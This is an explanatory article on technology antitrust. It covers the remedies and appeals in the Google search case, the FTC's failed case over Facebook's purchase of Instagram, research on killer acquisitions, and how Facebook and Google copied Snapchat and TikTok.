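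The study left out phones, where Google is strongest and where changing the default may be harder. The participants were better educated and richer than most Americans, and people who take paid surveys may be unusually willing to change their habits for $10. Microsoft supplied the Bing data, three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another, Matthew Gentzkow, had been a litigation consultant for Google. With ties to both companies, the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

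The study also suggests that Microsoft could have done better with a much larger trial campaign, though it probably still wouldn't have overtaken Google. Microsoft's refunds in 2008 rewarded people for shopping rather than for two weeks of ordinary searching, and its search engine was probably worse then. Microsoft could make Bing the default in its own browser, but by the time Bing was good enough to surprise people, most had moved to Chrome or a phone.

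### Remedies, AI and the appeals

Mehta announced his remedies on 2 September 2025. The government had asked him to make Google sell Chrome, and perhaps Android later, and to ban it from paying for defaults. Google thought he should simply prohibit exclusive contracts. His decision was closer to Google's position on the biggest questions, although he added several duties that Google had opposed:

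| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Exclusive contracts | Banned for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini AI app |
| Payments for defaults | Allowed, but Google can't make them depend on keeping its product in place for more than a year |
| Selling Chrome or Android | Refused |
| Search data | Google must share some index and user data with qualified competitors, but no advertising data |
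| Search results and advertisements | Google must supply them to qualified competitors, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Choice screens | Refused |
| Length of the order | Six years; Google wanted three and the government up to ten |

No witness at the original trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing put them at the centre of the argument. By then, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots such as ChatGPT for information they used to look up on Google. Mehta didn't think chatbots were close to replacing search engines, but he saw them as possible "game changers". He noted that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, except perhaps Microsoft.

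This led him to extend the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI products, so that Google couldn't use the same methods to win the next market. But the new competition also gave him a reason to be cautious about breaking up the company or forbidding its payments. He wrote that the case required him to predict the future, which was "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte".

Judge Mehta refused to ban Google's payments for default placement partly because he thought a ban could cripple some of the partners that received them. Google would have saved billions of dollars at the expense of Apple, Mozilla and phone makers. Bing might not have gained much either if Apple had kept Google as the default without being paid.

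The experiment offers some support for his view of choice screens. In the model, showing one to Chrome users would raise Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points, because people would choose the engine they already knew. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its share by 39 points, but many people would be left with an engine they disliked, and the researchers put the cost at $73 per person per year. The most promising idea, which has no equivalent in Mehta's order, was to make Bing the default for a while and then ask people to choose. This would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

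Mehta's order does include data sharing, which would hardly change market shares, according to the same model. But that estimate covers only click and query data, and only Bing. The order also includes part of Google's index and access to its search results. Those could be far more useful to a new company without its own index than to Microsoft. The same might be true for an AI company that needs current web pages to answer questions, if it qualifies.

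Both sides appealed in early 2026. In July the government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling but overturn the decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argued that without a ban on such payments, Google would remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Annual contracts let competitors bid every year, but that does little for a company that earns too little per search to win.

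Google wants the court to throw out the whole ruling. In an October filing, it argued that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Few people would dispute that principle. The disagreement is over whether paying billions of dollars for exclusive defaults counts as competition on the merits.

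In early December 2026 the appeal was still undecided. The Justice Department and Google had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They were also fighting in the trial court over how to carry out the remedies. Google complained that the government's demands went beyond Mehta's order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Any competitor planning to build on Google's data therefore has to allow for the possibility that the appeals court will change or cancel the terms.

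## Facebook's purchase of Instagram and the court case over it

On 9 April 2012 Facebook announced that it would buy Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, for $1 billion in cash and shares. Like Google before it bought YouTube, Facebook was working on its own product when a start-up got ahead of it. Both companies bought the start-up and kept its name. But YouTube took almost nothing from Google's search business, while Instagram let people share photos with friends, one of the main things they did on Facebook. Eight years later the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had allowed the purchase, sued to undo it.

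### Facebook's own photo app

Facebook had almost 850 million monthly users at the end of 2011, but it had designed its service for computers and was struggling on phones. Instagram, which Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger launched in October 2010, was made for phones. Users could take a photo, improve it with a filter and post it to their followers in one app.

Facebook was building a mobile photo app too, but slowly. In September 2011 Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, complained to colleagues that Instagram had become a large and viable competitor while Facebook was getting organised. Facebook released its app, Facebook Camera, in May 2012, six weeks after agreeing to buy Instagram, and withdrew it two years later. Zuckerberg testified in 2025 that he had thought Instagram was better at making such an app, "so I wanted to buy them" (Fortune, 2025).

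Google Video had competed with YouTube for more than a year before Google gave up and bought YouTube. But Facebook bought Instagram before the public had tried Facebook Camera, so we can't know whether Facebook Camera would have lost, or how badly.

| | YouTube, October 2006 | Instagram, April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced price | $1.65 billion | $1 billion |
| Users | about 72 million | about 30 million |
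| Employees | about 65 | 13 |
| Revenue | very little | none |
| Later revenue | more than $60 billion in 2025 | $32.4 billion in 2021, from advertising |

Facebook agreed to pay about $33 per Instagram user, and Google paid about $23 per YouTube user, though the two companies counted users differently. Facebook's price was twice the $500 million at which investors had valued Instagram days earlier. The final cost fell to roughly $715 million because Facebook's shares dropped sharply between the announcement and the closing in September.

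Both figures now look tiny. By 2021, the year Facebook renamed itself Meta, Instagram brought in more than a quarter of the company's revenue. In 2025, Instagram passed 3 billion monthly users.

### What Zuckerberg wrote

In February 2012 Zuckerberg asked David Ebersman, Facebook's chief financial officer, whether the company should try to buy one or two of the new mobile social apps, such as Instagram and Path. These businesses were young, he wrote, but they already had networks and could be "very disruptive to us" if they grew large. He also thought Facebook was "vulnerable in mobile", according to The Independent's *Unseen emails reveal Zuckerberg bought Instagram as it 'can hurt us'*.

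Ebersman asked what the purpose was. His list of possibilities, which appears in slides the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) published for a hearing on large technology firms, included neutralising a potential competitor, acquiring talent, and integrating the apps with Facebook to improve its service. Zuckerberg replied that it was a combination of neutralising a potential competitor and integrating the apps.

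He wrote that social products have network effects and that there are only so many "social mechanics", or basic ways for people to interact in an app, left to invent. Once a company has won with one of them, others find it hard to displace that company without doing something different. MyJoyOnline quotes him as writing that "what we're really buying is time". Even if new competitors appeared, he argued, Facebook would have a year or more to build in the features of the apps it had bought before anyone else got close to those apps' scale.

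He expected that by then Facebook would already offer hundreds of millions of people the same thing as a later start-up, so a pre-emptive purchase could be worthwhile even if new rivals kept appearing.

Forty-five minutes later he wrote to Ebersman again to say he hadn't meant to imply that Facebook would be buying these companies "to prevent them from competing with us in any way", according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Bought Instagram To Neutralize A Competitor, Emails Show*.

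At the 2025 trial, the FTC's lawyer, Daniel Matheson, asked Zuckerberg about the exchange. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Defends Strategy Behind Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* describes Zuckerberg as acknowledging in his first reply to Ebersman that neutralising a competitor was one of his motives. Zuckerberg said this reading mischaracterised the email. He said he had written it when he was first considering a purchase, and that it didn't capture everything that interested him about Instagram.

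The follow-up message is hard to believe, because it denies a motive that Zuckerberg had just accepted and explained at some length. But the first message also supports part of Meta's account. Zuckerberg wanted Instagram's features, and Facebook did go on to invest in the app. He seems to have wanted both a better product and one fewer competitor.

In another message that the FTC quoted, he worried that Google might buy Instagram and add features that copied Facebook's. On the day of the announcement, he told an employee who had warned him about Instagram that "one thing about startups though is you can often acquire them".

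Facebook bought the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014 for an announced $19 billion, when it had about 450 million monthly users and 55 employees. The FTC argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would build its own social network. WhatsApp was therefore a potential rival, whereas Instagram was already competing for photos. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it couldn't reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. WhatsApp played almost no part in the American ruling, because both sides agreed that it was outside the market in dispute.

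### The FTC's case

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020. James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, dismissed the first complaint because the agency had given almost no support for its claim that Facebook was a monopoly. He let a longer version proceed in 2022. The trial, held without a jury, began in April 2025 and lasted more than six weeks. In November he ruled for Meta.

The FTC had to prove that Meta had monopoly power in some market and that it had kept this power by means other than competing on merit. Judge Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided only the first issue, so he did not rule on whether buying Instagram harmed competition.

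The FTC called the market "personal social networking", meaning apps that people use to keep up with friends and family. It included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. It argued that TikTok and YouTube were for entertainment, so they couldn't replace an app that people use to see things like a cousin's wedding photos.

Boasberg accepted that such a market might have existed in 2012. By January 2025, however, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos, largely short ones made by strangers and picked by an algorithm. Boasberg gave several reasons for the change, including faster phone networks, better recommendation software and stale lists of friends. People had also moved their personal news into private messages and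 group chats, so there were fewer public posts.

The FTC can ask for this kind of court order when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Boasberg took the present tense literally, so the FTC had to show that Meta was a monopoly in 2025.

The agency first tried to show this directly, by pointing to Meta's high profits, the growing number of advertisements and users' falling opinion of the company. Boasberg replied that profits can also come from good management or lucky investments, and that the FTC's experts hadn't ruled these out. Meta's expected returns had risen as its apps became more like TikTok, which would be surprising if those returns came from a monopoly over friends' posts. He found that users' opinions mostly followed the news about Meta.

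Boasberg concluded from two pieces of evidence that people don't mind the advertisements much. Facebook shows no advertisements to a small test group, and those users spend only 7 percent more time on the app than others. In Europe, where Meta has to offer ad-free versions for a monthly fee, fewer than one user in 10,000 pays.

### What people do when an app disappears

Courts usually define a market by asking whether a single company that owned every product in it could profitably raise prices by about 5 percent. If it could, the market is complete, but if too many customers would switch to other products, those products belong in the market too. Facebook and Instagram are free, so Boasberg asked whether their owner could profitably make them about 5 percent worse, for instance by adding advertisements.

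Nobody had tested that. The closest test was an experiment by John List, an economist whom Meta hired as an expert witness. List recruited 6,000 people and tracked the time they spent on each phone app. After four weeks, he offered some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram, while a control group got a fixed weekly payment. The people he paid to cut back used the app about two-thirds less, and he looked at where that time went.

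In both groups, the largest share went to YouTube. This could be because people already spent a lot of time there, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of the person's time before the experiment. Suppose someone normally spends 10 percent of their phone time on YouTube and gives it 25 percent of the freed time. The ratio is 2.5, which suggests that YouTube is replacing something they got from the missing app. A ratio of 1 would mean that YouTube got the same share of the freed time as it normally gets of their phone time.

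| Ratio for people paid to use less of | Meta's other app | TikTok | YouTube | Snapchat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Instagram | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

These figures count against the FTC's market definition, which included Snapchat but excluded TikTok and YouTube. By this measure, TikTok and YouTube were both closer substitutes than Snapchat for each of Meta's apps.

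The court also had evidence from times when an app suddenly became unavailable:

| Event | What users did |
|---|---|
| YouTube fails for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rises 7 percent |
| India bans TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time on Facebook is up more than 60 percent and on Instagram 150 percent |
| Meta's apps fail for several hours, 2021 | TikTok gains the most time and YouTube the second most; Snapchat gains less than a third as much as TikTok |
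| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Time on Instagram rises 58 or 72 percent, depending on the measurement, and on Facebook 10 or 12 percent |

India is the only case that shows lasting effects. Many things changed there in 2020 besides the ban, so List compared India with a weighted average of other countries whose usage had followed India's before the ban. In this "synthetic India", time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose about 25 percent. Instagram use in the actual India roughly doubled relative to that comparison. Some of the increase may have come from Instagram launching its own short videos there within days of the ban.

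Meta also estimated internally in 2021 that Facebook users who had installed TikTok spent 17 to 26 percent less time on Facebook because of it. Meta was spending about $4 billion a year on Reels, its answer to TikTok, which suggests that it regarded TikTok as a competitor.

The evidence makes it hard to deny that TikTok competes with Meta for people's time, but it is less certain whether TikTok competes closely enough. An outage removes an app completely rather than making it 5 percent worse, and a person who can't open Instagram for an afternoon may react in ways they never would to a few extra advertisements. Boasberg admitted this, and said that no evidence is perfect.

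Another problem with counting time is that nearly everything enjoyable uses it up. In a separate analysis, List followed almost 50,000 of Meta's users and checked which apps they used more when they spent less time on Facebook or Instagram. YouTube had the strongest relationship with Meta's apps of any single app, but some whole categories, such as games, had a stronger one, and few people would say that games keep Facebook from becoming a monopoly. The paid experiment is better evidence because it adjusts for what people did before, and no apps besides those in the table stood out.

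The FTC responded by comparing Meta to a town's only supermarket starting to sell pet food. The supermarket now competes with pet shops, but people still have nowhere else to buy groceries. Boasberg didn't think this matched the order of events. People were leaving Facebook for TikTok before Meta had Reels, so they must have been giving up something else, including friends' posts. People also went to TikTok during the 2021 outage, when Reels was still new.

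He also calculated Meta's share of the time people spent in the market, which was about 30 percent with TikTok and YouTube included. He thought including YouTube was more debatable. With TikTok but not YouTube, Meta's share was 54 percent by the FTC's expert's figures, down from an estimated 58 percent in 2022. American courts rarely find a monopoly below about 65 or 70 percent, so the FTC needed to keep TikTok out of the market definition to have much chance of winning.

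### The cellophane problem

The best-known objection to this kind of evidence comes from a 1956 case about cellophane, the clear wrapping that du Pont made. A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would drive away too many customers, so its customers always appear to have alternatives. Suppose, with invented prices, that cellophane would sell for $1 in a competitive market, but its only maker charges $2 and would lose too many customers to foil or waxed paper if it charged more. An investigator who tests a rise from $2 to $2.10 will see those customers leave and decide that foil and cellophane share a market. A test starting from $1 might have shown that cellophane was a market by itself.

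The *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) argues that Boasberg made this mistake. If Meta already had a monopoly, its apps were already worse than they would have been with real competition, so measurements from recent years use the wrong baseline. The brief also objects that he looked for the single market in which Meta operates today. A company can be in several markets at once, just as a light beer can compete in both a light beer market and a market for all beer. The brief says the relevant market is the one where the purchases might have reduced competition.

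Boasberg had considered the cellophane problem in his ruling and pointed out that it can't explain why people rushed to Instagram when TikTok went offline. If Instagram were unusually bad because of a monopoly, fewer people would have chosen it. He also thought advertisements had too little effect to distort the results, because removing all of them raised Facebook use by 7 percent, while installing TikTok cut it by 17 to 26 percent.

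The economists read the 7 percent figure the other way. They argue that if Meta could win back so little use by removing every advertisement, it loses little by showing them, which is consistent with monopoly power. This is a fair objection to Boasberg's reasoning, which treated users' tolerance of advertisements as a reason to doubt that Meta was exploiting them. But users may also tolerate the advertisements because they are good or easy to scroll past, so the figure doesn't settle the question for either side.

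The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that favours stronger enforcement, also complained that Boasberg gave too much weight to Meta's experiments. His reliance on them is understandable, because the FTC had produced no measurements of its own showing what people switched to. Boasberg also doubted that the FTC's main economic expert, Scott Hemphill, could be objective, because Hemphill had urged the agency to bring the case before it hired him.

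### The appeal

The FTC appealed the ruling in January 2026. It said in a statement that Meta had kept an illegal monopoly for over a decade by buying the companies that threatened it. Law360 (2026) reported that observers expected the ruling to be difficult to overturn.

The FTC probably has a better chance on the question of timing. Appeals courts are reluctant to redo a trial judge's findings of fact, such as whether people treat TikTok as a substitute, but they decide for themselves what a law means. In its opening brief in May, the FTC said no other court had required it to prove a violation at the time of the final decision, according to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia supported the FTC, arguing that a company should answer for its position at the time the government sues, according to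 MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC* (2026).

That rule is attractive because, under Boasberg's reading, a monopolist with enough legal resources could try to prolong a case until the market changed. This case took almost five years from the first complaint to the ruling, and Boasberg noted that he had not mentioned TikTok in his opinions on the early motions to dismiss. On the other hand, if TikTok has ended Meta's monopoly, splitting up the company in the late 2020s would be a poor way to help people who used Instagram in 2015. Fines or damages would suit an old violation better, but under the law it relied on, the FTC can seek only orders about present or future conduct.

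Meta told the appeals court in August that the FTC's reading was unprecedented and went against recent Supreme Court decisions (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). It repeated that friends' posts made up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

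### Hundreds of purchases nobody remembers

Instagram and YouTube are famous because they became enormous, so these two deals alone don't show how often large technology firms buy companies that become this large, or how often their purchases work. Several studies have looked at larger groups of deals.

In 2021 the FTC published a study of purchases that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them under merger law. The FTC counted 616 purchases worth more than $1 million, or about one a month for each company. Where the FTC knew the age of the purchased firm, at least 39 percent were under five years old. More than three-quarters of the deals included agreements that stopped founders or important employees from working for competitors. Most of the deals were small, but 94 were above the usual reporting threshold and were exempt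 from reporting. The FTC did not measure whether any of the deals harmed competition.

In *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 purchases made by the same five companies from 2015 to 2017. In about 60 percent of cases, the buyer had discontinued the product under its original name. Gautier and Lamesch thought the companies were mainly buying technology and staff to use in their own products, instead of doing the research themselves. They found only one possible killer acquisition, Facebook's purchase of Masquerade, which made selfie filters.

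The figure of one in 175 may be too low. Outsiders can see that an app has vanished but can't know what it would have become, and a small app with a good idea could be a greater threat than they would guess from its user numbers. The count also can't include start-ups that changed their plans in order to be bought.

The best evidence that killer acquisitions happen comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Drugs are much easier to study than apps because databases record which disease each drug is meant to treat, how it is meant to work and whether anyone is still developing it, so the researchers could see whether a purchased project overlapped with something the buyer already had.

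Most experimental drugs fail, so a cancelled project doesn't by itself show that the buyer was protecting its existing products. But acquired projects that overlapped with those products were about 23 percent less likely to continue than those with no overlap, a difference that wouldn't be expected if buyers cancelled drugs only because the science was disappointing. The difference was concentrated among buyers with few competitors or many years left on their patents, which had the most profit to protect. This is the replacement effect from Arrow's theory, applied to an incumbent that buys an invention in order not to use it. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies must notify the authorities.

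In one case in the paper, the American drug maker Questcor sold Acthar, a treatment for infant spasms, and raised the price from $40 a vial in 2001 to more than $34,000. In 2013 it bought the American rights to a similar drug, Synacthen, but didn't develop it. The company that later bought Questcor paid $100 million in 2017 to settle the FTC's complaint.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the drug purchases in their sample were killer acquisitions. This percentage shouldn't be applied to apps. A buyer can stop developing a drug and use its patent to keep everyone else from making it for years, but a programmer can rebuild a closed app in a few months and may even hire some of the people who made the first one.

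### Do large firms frighten off investors?

Purchases might also harm competition by discouraging investment in start-ups. Some investors speak of a "kill zone" around the large platforms, where they won't fund a start-up because they expect the platform to copy it or buy it cheaply. The more common argument is that purchases encourage people to found start-ups, because they hope to sell to Google or Facebook for a fortune.

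Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales explain in *Kill Zone* (2020) how the prospect of a sale could discourage investment. A new social app depends on enthusiasts who try it early, despite the bother of learning it and leaving their friends behind. If they expect Facebook to buy the app and add its best features to Facebook, they may as well wait. The start-up then attracts fewer users, so Facebook would pay less for it and investors are less willing to fund it.

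One study examined software companies that Google and Facebook bought for more than $500 million between 2006 and 2018. In the three years after a purchase, venture capital investment in similar start-ups fell by more than 40 percent relative to the rest of the software industry.

Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer reached a different result in a 2022 study of almost 400 purchases by the five large technology companies. They found that venture capital in the same line of business rose in the United States and Europe after a purchase, but the effect faded after several quarters.

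The two results may be compatible. Prado and Bauer included many more purchases, most of them small, and looked at a shorter period. Investors may take a modest deal as a sign that a field is worth entering, but a huge one as a sign that somebody has already won it. However, large firms tend to pay $500 million for a start-up when its field is fashionable, and investment in fashionable fields often falls later whether or not anyone buys the leader. The first study includes only a handful of such deals, so it is difficult to tell whether a fall in investment reflects a kill zone or a passing fashion.

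### Instagram without Facebook

These studies can't show what would have happened to Instagram without the purchase, because they compare averages across many deals and Instagram was an extreme outlier. The purchase clearly wasn't a killer acquisition, since Facebook kept the app and helped it grow. If it created a kill zone, the affected start-ups were never founded or funded, so no one can identify them.

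Instagram was probably safer on its own than YouTube had been. It had just raised $50 million, photos cost far less to store and send than videos, and no industry was preparing to sue it. Facebook did give it access to an existing advertising business, experience in fighting spam and thousands of engineers. Systrom testified at the trial that Zuckerberg had later held back staff and money because he saw Instagram's growth as a threat to Facebook. Systrom left the company in 2018 after disagreements with Zuckerberg, so he isn't a neutral witness, but his account fits the replacement effect for an incumbent that owns both products.

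Snapchat refused a reported $3 billion from Facebook in 2013 and survived. It still has hundreds of millions of users, though it has struggled to make a profit. An independent Instagram might have done better or worse, but it could at least have competed with Facebook for people's photos during the six years before TikTok reached the United States. Users might then have had fewer advertisements or better privacy.

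## Copying instead of buying: Google+, Stories, Reels and Shorts

A large firm that can't buy a rival can still copy it. By 2011 Google had no realistic hope of buying Facebook, so it built its own social network. Snapchat turned down an offer from Facebook, which eventually copied Snapchat's best-known feature. Facebook and YouTube later imitated TikTok, a short-video app from the Chinese company ByteDance.

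People often attribute the results to distribution, a firm's ability to put a product in front of users, for instance by adding a button to an app they open every day. If distribution decides these contests, the firm with the biggest audience should nearly always win.

| Copy | Original | Where people found it | What they had to do | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google+, 2011–2019 | Facebook | Its own site, with links across Google | Rebuild a network of friends | 90 percent of visits under five seconds |
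| Poke, 2012–2014 | Snapchat | A separate app | Install it and persuade friends to do the same | A few days of popularity |
| Instagram Stories, since 2016 | Snapchat | The top of Instagram | Nothing new | 250 million people a day within a year |
| Lasso, 2018–2020 | TikTok | A separate app | Install it and put up with fewer videos | Too little for Facebook to keep it open |
| Reels, since 2020 | TikTok | Inside Instagram, later Facebook too | Nothing new | More than $50 billion a year in revenue |
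| Shorts, since 2020 | TikTok | Inside YouTube | Nothing new | About 200 billion views a day |

### Google+ and its 540 million users

Google+ opened in June 2011, after Google had tried social networking with Orkut, Friend Connect and Buzz. Like Facebook, it had profiles, photos and a stream of friends' posts. It also tried to fix a fault in Facebook, where users mostly shared each post with all their friends, so a boss might see party photos. Google+ users sorted people into Circles, such as family or colleagues, and chose which Circles saw each post.

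When Google copied Facebook with Google+, Facebook took the threat seriously. Antonio García Martínez, who worked at Facebook at the time, recalls in *Chaos Monkeys* (2016) that Zuckerberg declared a company-wide "lockdown" so that staff could match the new features. Facebook was copying Google+ within months.

Google+ had 10 million users after two weeks and 90 million by the end of 2011. But comScore estimated that in January 2012 the average user spent 3.3 minutes on the site, while the average Facebook user spent 7.5 hours on Facebook.

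Many people had joined Google+ without much wanting to. From November 2011 Google used Google+ profiles as the account behind YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other services. It also limited what people without a Google+ account could do on popular sites, according to gHacks' *Google to shut down Google+*. In 2013 Google made people use Google+ to comment on YouTube, and Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, posted his first comment there in eight years to complain about the change.

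In October 2013 Google said that 540 million people a month were using Google+ in some way. That count treated anyone who commented on a YouTube video as an active user, even if they had never visited the Google+ site. Google also said that 300 million people used the stream of posts. The other 240 million, or 44 percent, had used only features that Google had attached to its other products. Neither figure measures how long people spent on Google+.

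Google later published a much less flattering number. *Project Strobe*, its October 2018 notice announcing the closure, reported that 90 percent of Google+ sessions lasted less than five seconds.

The figure may make Google+ look slightly worse than it was. Some of the remaining tenth of sessions could have come from devoted users, and Google had a reason to play down the service, because the same notice disclosed a flaw that might have exposed profile data from up to 500,000 accounts. Price (2018), in *Google is Shutting Google+ Down Even Sooner After a New Leak*, reported a second flaw, which may have affected 52.5 million users. Google then brought the closure forward from August to April 2019. The flaws affected the timing, but Google probably wouldn't have closed a thriving rival to Facebook because of them.

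Most people's friends weren't on Google+. A survey in August 2011 estimated that 13 percent of American adults had joined, so someone with 200 Facebook friends could expect to find about 26 of them there, most of whom hardly ever looked at it. The number would have varied with who those friends were, since the first users were mostly young men. To move their social life from Facebook, people had to persuade their friends to move too, and Circles weren't a big enough improvement to justify the effort.

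Google knew whom people emailed, but those contacts included landlords, plumbers and former partners as well as friends. In 2010, Google Buzz had used Gmail contacts to choose whom people followed and could show those lists publicly. Complaints led to a settlement with the FTC. On Google+, users had to build their Circles by hand.

In 2014 Google argued that Google+ mattered less as a competitor to Facebook than as a way to connect what it knew about each user across its services. Judged that way, the project achieved something, though a company doesn't need a social network to give people a single account. Google Photos, which began as part of Google+, also became very popular after Google separated it in 2015.

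### Poke and the $3 billion offer

Snapchat, which launched in 2011, let people send photos that disappeared after a few seconds. Facebook released its own version, Poke, in December 2012 after about two weeks of work. Poke briefly topped Apple's download chart, then fell. Facebook withdrew it in 2014 and tried again that year with Slingshot, which made people send a photo back before they could see the one they had received. Fox Business' *It's Official* lists both among Facebook's failed copies.

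Unlike Google+, Poke used the list of friends people already had on Facebook. But those friends still had to install a second app, and most people who liked disappearing photos already had Snapchat. The list may even have put some of them off, because by 2012 many teenagers had parents and teachers on Facebook, and getting away from those adults was probably part of Snapchat's appeal.

In 2013 Facebook offered $3 billion for Snapchat, according to CBS News' *Instagram's Stories Are More Popular Than Snapchat* (2017). The offer was three times the announced price of Instagram, though Snapchat had practically no revenue. Evan Spiegel, Snapchat's co-founder and chief executive, refused. When its parent company, Snap, went public in March 2017, investors valued it at about $24 billion. The offering was the largest by a technology firm in three years, according to Fortune's *Snap Shares Can’t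 Stand the Pressure From Instagram Stories* (2017).

### Instagram Stories

Snapchat introduced Stories in 2013. A story is a series of photos or short videos that all of a user's friends can watch for 24 hours. Instagram added the same feature, under the same name, in August 2016. Kevin Systrom, Instagram's co-founder, openly credited Snapchat.

Instagram showed new stories in a row at the top of the app. The feature had 100 million daily users after two months and 200 million by April 2017. Rao (2017), in *Instagram Stories Reaches a Major Milestone*, noted that this was a third of Instagram's 600 million users. By June it had 250 million, compared with Snapchat's most recently reported 166 million, according to Shen (2017), in *Snapchat’s Stock Dips After Instagram Stories Hits Another Major Milestone*.

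Those totals measure different things. MacRumors (2017) pointed out that Snapchat's number included everyone who used the app for anything, such as sending a text message, so Instagram Stories alone had more users than all of Snapchat. But Instagram was counting people who watched stories, which takes only a tap at the top of the screen, and it wouldn't tell CBS News how many people posted them.

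A user might still prefer to post stories on Instagram if they had a larger audience there, even if a smaller share of it watched. Suppose someone has 300 followers on Instagram and 40 friends on Snapchat. If 20 percent of the Instagram followers and 60 percent of the Snapchat friends watch a story, it gets 60 viewers on Instagram and 24 on Snapchat. Instagram users also kept the followers they had spent years collecting, so they didn't have to build a new audience.

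Asked whether Instagram Stories scared him, Spiegel said that "just because Yahoo has a search box, it doesn't mean they're Google". But Snapchat's number of daily users, which had risen 31 percent in the three quarters before Instagram Stories launched, rose only a little over 8 percent in the next three, according to Axios (2017). Instagram probably deserves some of the blame. But growth of 31 percent in nine months rarely lasts, and Snap also told investors that its own app had been performing poorly.

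Snapchat survived and had about 477 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. Many of them use it mainly to exchange private messages with close friends, which a public feature on Instagram doesn't replace. Instagram's copy seems to have limited Snapchat's growth, especially among people who had never used it, rather than drawing away most of its users.

Facebook added nearly identical stories to its main app in March 2017 and reported 150 million daily viewers 14 months later, in May 2018. Instagram had reached that number in five months, even though it had only 600 million monthly users at the time, against Facebook's 2.2 billion. Instagram users were already used to taking photos for their followers, whereas people also used Facebook for news, groups and birthday reminders.

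### Vine and Lasso

Twitter owned a leading short-video app years before TikTok existed. In October 2012 it bought Vine, reportedly for $30 million, and launched it three months later. Millions of people watched Vine's six-second looping videos, and some of the performers became famous.

Like Google with YouTube, Twitter had bought a promising video service, Vine, early. But Twitter was losing money and never built a good way for Vine's performers to earn money. Instagram added 15-second videos in June 2013, and YouTube already paid its creators a share of advertising revenue, so Vine's stars could go elsewhere. In 2015 a group of them asked Twitter to pay them for regular videos and to improve the app. The two sides didn't reach an agreement, and many of the stars stopped posting. Twitter announced in October 2016 that it would close Vine.

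Given TikTok's later success, this may have been a terrible mistake, but Twitter would have had to spend heavily for years to find out, as Google did with YouTube, and it had much less to spend than Google.

In November 2018 Facebook released Lasso, an American app for short videos set to music, much like TikTok. People could sign in with their Facebook or Instagram accounts, but they had to download a separate app, and it had far fewer videos than TikTok. Facebook closed Lasso in July 2020.

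### Why TikTok didn't need people's friends

TikTok opens with a video that its software has chosen, usually from someone the viewer has never heard of. TikTok hasn't published every detail of how the software works, but the main steps are fairly clear.

When someone uploads a clip, TikTok shows it to a limited number of people whose past behaviour suggests they might like it. The software records whether they watch to the end, play it again, share it or swipe it away. If enough of them like it, TikTok shows it to more people with similar habits. Each reaction also updates the software's prediction of what that viewer will want next. In 2020 TikTok said that an uploader's number of followers was not a direct factor in its recommendations, so a first clip from someone with no followers can reach a large audience.

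Short clips make this learning fast. A person watching 20-second videos reacts to 180 of them in an hour, while a person watching ten-minute videos reacts to six. Even a new user who stays for ten minutes gives TikTok about 30 reactions without following anyone or filling in a form.

If a new service attracts 1 percent of Americans, it has about 3.4 million users. On a friend network of that size, someone with 200 friends will find roughly two of them and will probably leave. On a video app of the same size, if one user in a hundred posts a clip each day, viewers will have 34,000 new clips a day to choose from. Someone who watches 100 a day needs to like only one in every 340 new clips, as long as the software can find the ones that viewer will like.

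TikTok still benefits from network effects, and more viewing gives its software more to learn from, much as clicks help a search engine. But viewers can replace the strangers they watch far more easily than they can replace friends and family. Viewers can also use several apps, and uploaders can post the same clip to all of them. TikTok videos became so common on Instagram that in February 2021 Instagram said it would recommend clips with another app's watermark less often.

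This makes it easier for a newcomer to enter the market. It also makes the newcomer easier to copy, because a large firm can offer a similar service without persuading whole groups of friends to move.

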